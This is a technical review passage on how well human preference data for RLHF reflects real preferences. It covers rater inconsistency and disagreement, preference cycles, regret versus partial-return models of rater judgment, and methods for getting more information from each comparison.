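Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers express no preference. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot responses, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When people scored two near-identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people scored how harmful requests were. On three pairs of requests that the team considered equivalent, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

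The PluriHarms ratings were scores, which Christiano and colleagues found less consistent than comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. More worryingly, they found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Random error around a shared opinion would not produce this pattern. However, the scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Nobody has yet shown that removing these raters produces a better reward model.

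### Disagreement within a group

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared ratings from trained in-house experts with ratings from a second group of people on 209 pairs of responses. Raters could call the first response better than the second, the same or worse. The groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite ratings on only 4.5%, so in most disagreements one group preferred one of the responses and the other rated them the same.

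The rate at which people agree with each other doesn't show whether they want different things. If 100 raters split evenly on a pair, they may all be guessing, or they may belong to two groups with firm opposing views. Asking each rater again would distinguish these cases, because guessers repeat their answer half the time and people with firm views nearly always do. If everyone shares the same preferences and makes independent mistakes, two people agree as often as one person agrees with herself. Only the amount by which agreement between people falls below self-agreement indicates real disagreement. The 68% and 70% above come from different tasks and scales, so they can't be used to measure this gap, but they show that individual inconsistency could account for much of what looks like a difference in values.

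Repeating questions may not reveal that raters interpret them differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can still answer consistently. If that is why they disagree, the remedy is clearer instructions rather than a separate model for each person.

Giving each response a single score hides firm disagreement between people, and training on that score can make the policy more one-sided than the group. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a short response and 40% always prefer a long one. The Bradley–Terry model gives the short response a score lead of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, the same as if everyone had a slight preference for it. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces both equally often, the best policy gives the short response 98% of the time. The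 40% who prefer the long response then get it only 2% of the time, even though the comparisons were accurate and the optimisation was correct.

### Cycles

Many algorithms can handle cyclic preferences, but evidence that people's comparisons of AI behaviour form cycles is limited. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), for example, tests such an algorithm on cycles created by judging one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. Measured rates of inconsistency tend to come from language models rather than people. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), when an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model preferred A to B and B to C, it failed to prefer A to C in 10.8% of cases.

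Cycles can occur at such a rate even if raters' preferences aren't cyclical. If a rater has a consistent order and answers each of three pairs correctly 80% of the time, her answers form a cycle with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Raters may also produce cycles by switching between criteria. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' answers as a mixture of several consistent orders, much as a group of people can produce a cycle even when each person is consistent.

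Preferences can also fail to fit a single score per item even when they form no cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) separates the log-odds of winning into a part that scores can explain and a cyclical remainder. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with log-odds of 1. Scores fitted to these two pairs predict that A beats C with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. Suppose A actually beats C with log-odds of 1.4, or 80% of the time. Spreading the gap of 0.6 evenly over the three pairs gives each a cyclical part of 0.2. Detecting this gap at two standard errors takes about 180 answers per pair, or 550 in all, but most preference datasets have one answer per pair.

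### Reward collected or good decisions

For clips of behaviour, the usual formula also assumes that raters compare the total reward within each clip (the *partial return*). Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that raters judge regret instead, a rule later used in contrastive preference learning.

The two rules can rank the same pair of clips differently. Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and can be collected only once, and arriving adds 50, so the best possible total is 45. In one clip, the van makes two moves away from the destination and picks up a coin on each. In the other, it makes two moves towards the destination.

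| | Coin detour | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | 0 | −2 |
| Best total from the clip's last position | 43 | 47 |
| Sum of the two | 43 | 45 |
| Regret (45 minus the sum) | 2 | 0 |
| Chance of being preferred, by partial return | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 12% | 88% |

Knox and colleagues tested the rules on a similar task. Workers recruited online learned the rewards as amounts of money, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 under the regret rule and 0.62 under partial return, while guessing gives 0.69. Leaving aside "same" answers, the rules typically gave the recorded answers probabilities of about 57% and 54%. Regret fits better, but neither rule predicts individual answers well. This may be due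 as much to close pairs as to a wrong rule.

The choice of rule mattered most when answers were scarce. With about 20 to 90 answers, learning under the regret rule produced a near-optimal policy more often than learning under partial return, but with about 180 or more, both always did. Partial return had an advantage in this comparison, because the team had collected a second batch of answers solely to help it. Without that batch, learning under partial return did worse than acting at random.

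Comparisons based on regret can also show whether a gamble is worth taking in cases where error-free comparisons based on reward can't. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10, and the safe option pays nothing. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who judges by reward gives the same answers for both prizes, preferring a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss. A rater who judges by regret prefers both outcomes of the gamble to the safe option when the prize is 11, and neither when it is 9.

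### When the learner assumes the wrong rule

If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, the "reward" it learns is the advantage of each action. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that this does little harm. The true advantage is zero for the best action in every state and negative for the others, so a policy that maximises it is still optimal. The algorithm also learns this policy faster, because each step's reward already shows whether the action was good. This may be why methods based on partial return work well despite fitting human answers poorly.

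The danger is that comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine whether a constant has been added to every learned value. In the van example, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has −2, so driving back and forth earns −2 per round trip. If the learned values are all too high by 1.5, each round trip earns +1, and driving back and forth forever earns more than arriving. If every such loop has a negative total, the policy will end the run even in tasks where it should carry on.

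Knox and colleagues checked this with simulated answers in 90 small grid worlds. They compared treating the advantage as a reward with taking the action of highest advantage. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 training runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted the direction of the difference in 73 of those. Including zero-reward steps after the end of a run brought the constant closer to its correct value but didn't remove the bias.

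### What raters believe and what they can't see

The regret model assumes that the system will act perfectly after the clip ends, but a rater may doubt that. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff, which is better only if the car drives well, or a longer, safer road.

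In one experiment, participants watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, a video of it drifting and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used 138 of 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs can change answers, but gives little idea of how much they do so in ordinary data collection.

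*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) handles such beliefs by adding the rater's estimate of future reward to the reward in the clip, and proves that a learner can still recover the rater's goals under this model. Raters also often can't observe everything that happened in the clip, and the paper leaves open how to account for both problems together.

Hidden failures can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy succeeds in 70% of runs and fails invisibly in another 20%, so it appears to succeed in 90%. A second policy succeeds in 80% of runs, and all its failures are visible. An otherwise perfect rater will favour the first policy, and more comparisons will only make the learner more confident in the wrong ranking.

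### Human and simulated answers on the same task

The clearest direct comparison of human and simulated raters is still the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, in which learning usually took more comparisons with human raters, up to about twice as many. Later human tests, such as OPRIDE's, compared learning methods rather than kinds of rater, so they don't provide a second estimate.

On the robot Ant, by contrast, human answers did better than simulated ones. Work by Knox and colleagues suggests a possible reason. In 100 random grid worlds, simulated answers based on regret led to near-optimal policies more often than those based on partial return, for every amount of data. A person who recognises good decisions can therefore be a more informative rater than a program that adds up rewards, even though the person makes more mistakes.

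With language models, the result also depends on which people the simulated rater is meant to represent. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 64% of pairs but with the other group on only 44%.

### Getting more from each answer

One reply is that a better model of rater error can correct for the noise. By the formula for majority votes, an answer from a rater who is right 90% of the time is worth 16 from one who is right 60% of the time, so it helps a great deal to know which raters are accurate. The factor of 16 is a best case, because developers would first have to use some answers to measure each rater's accuracy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes asking each rater some questions twice and paying them according to how often their answers match. In theory, this can work better than checking answers against an expert's if careful raters rarely contradict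 themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues object that no error model can recover a preference the rater doesn't have.

Developers can also change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery task to test three ways of doing this:

| Change | People per group | Effect on how well answers fit the intended rule |
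|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant for both rules |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Significant for both rules |
| Teach it on one task, then collect answers on another | 10 | Significant for partial return only |
| Ask about "immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making" | 9 | Small, and significant for partial return only |

Showing people the true figures requires already knowing the reward, so only teaching and rewording are practical. Most of the changes improved the learned rewards, but teaching partial return on the same task made them worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't report how many comparisons any of the changes saved. In the experiment with two tasks, untrained people's answers fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted partial return. This supports the 2022 finding, though much of the same team produced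 both results.

Allowing "same" as an answer could save many comparisons on close pairs. A rater who reliably said "same" whenever two scores were within 0.5 of each other would give as much information in one answer as about 64 forced choices. But people differ on how close two options must be to count as "same", as the disagreements between the experts and the other group show. Knox and colleagues handle "same" and "can't tell" as Christiano and colleagues did, but neither team measured how many comparisons these answers save.

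Response time could show how strong a preference is. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and it builds up faster for stronger preferences. The model gives the same logistic probabilities as Bradley–Terry and also predicts how long each choice takes. Distinguishing a score difference of 5 from one of 6 by win rates alone takes about 2,000 comparisons for each. The model predicts that the average decision is 16% quicker for the larger difference, so about 100 perfectly timed answers for each would be enough. But real response times include the time spent watching the clips or reading the responses, and a long text slows down even an easy choice. None of the experiments above used response times in training, so they did not test this twentyfold reduction.
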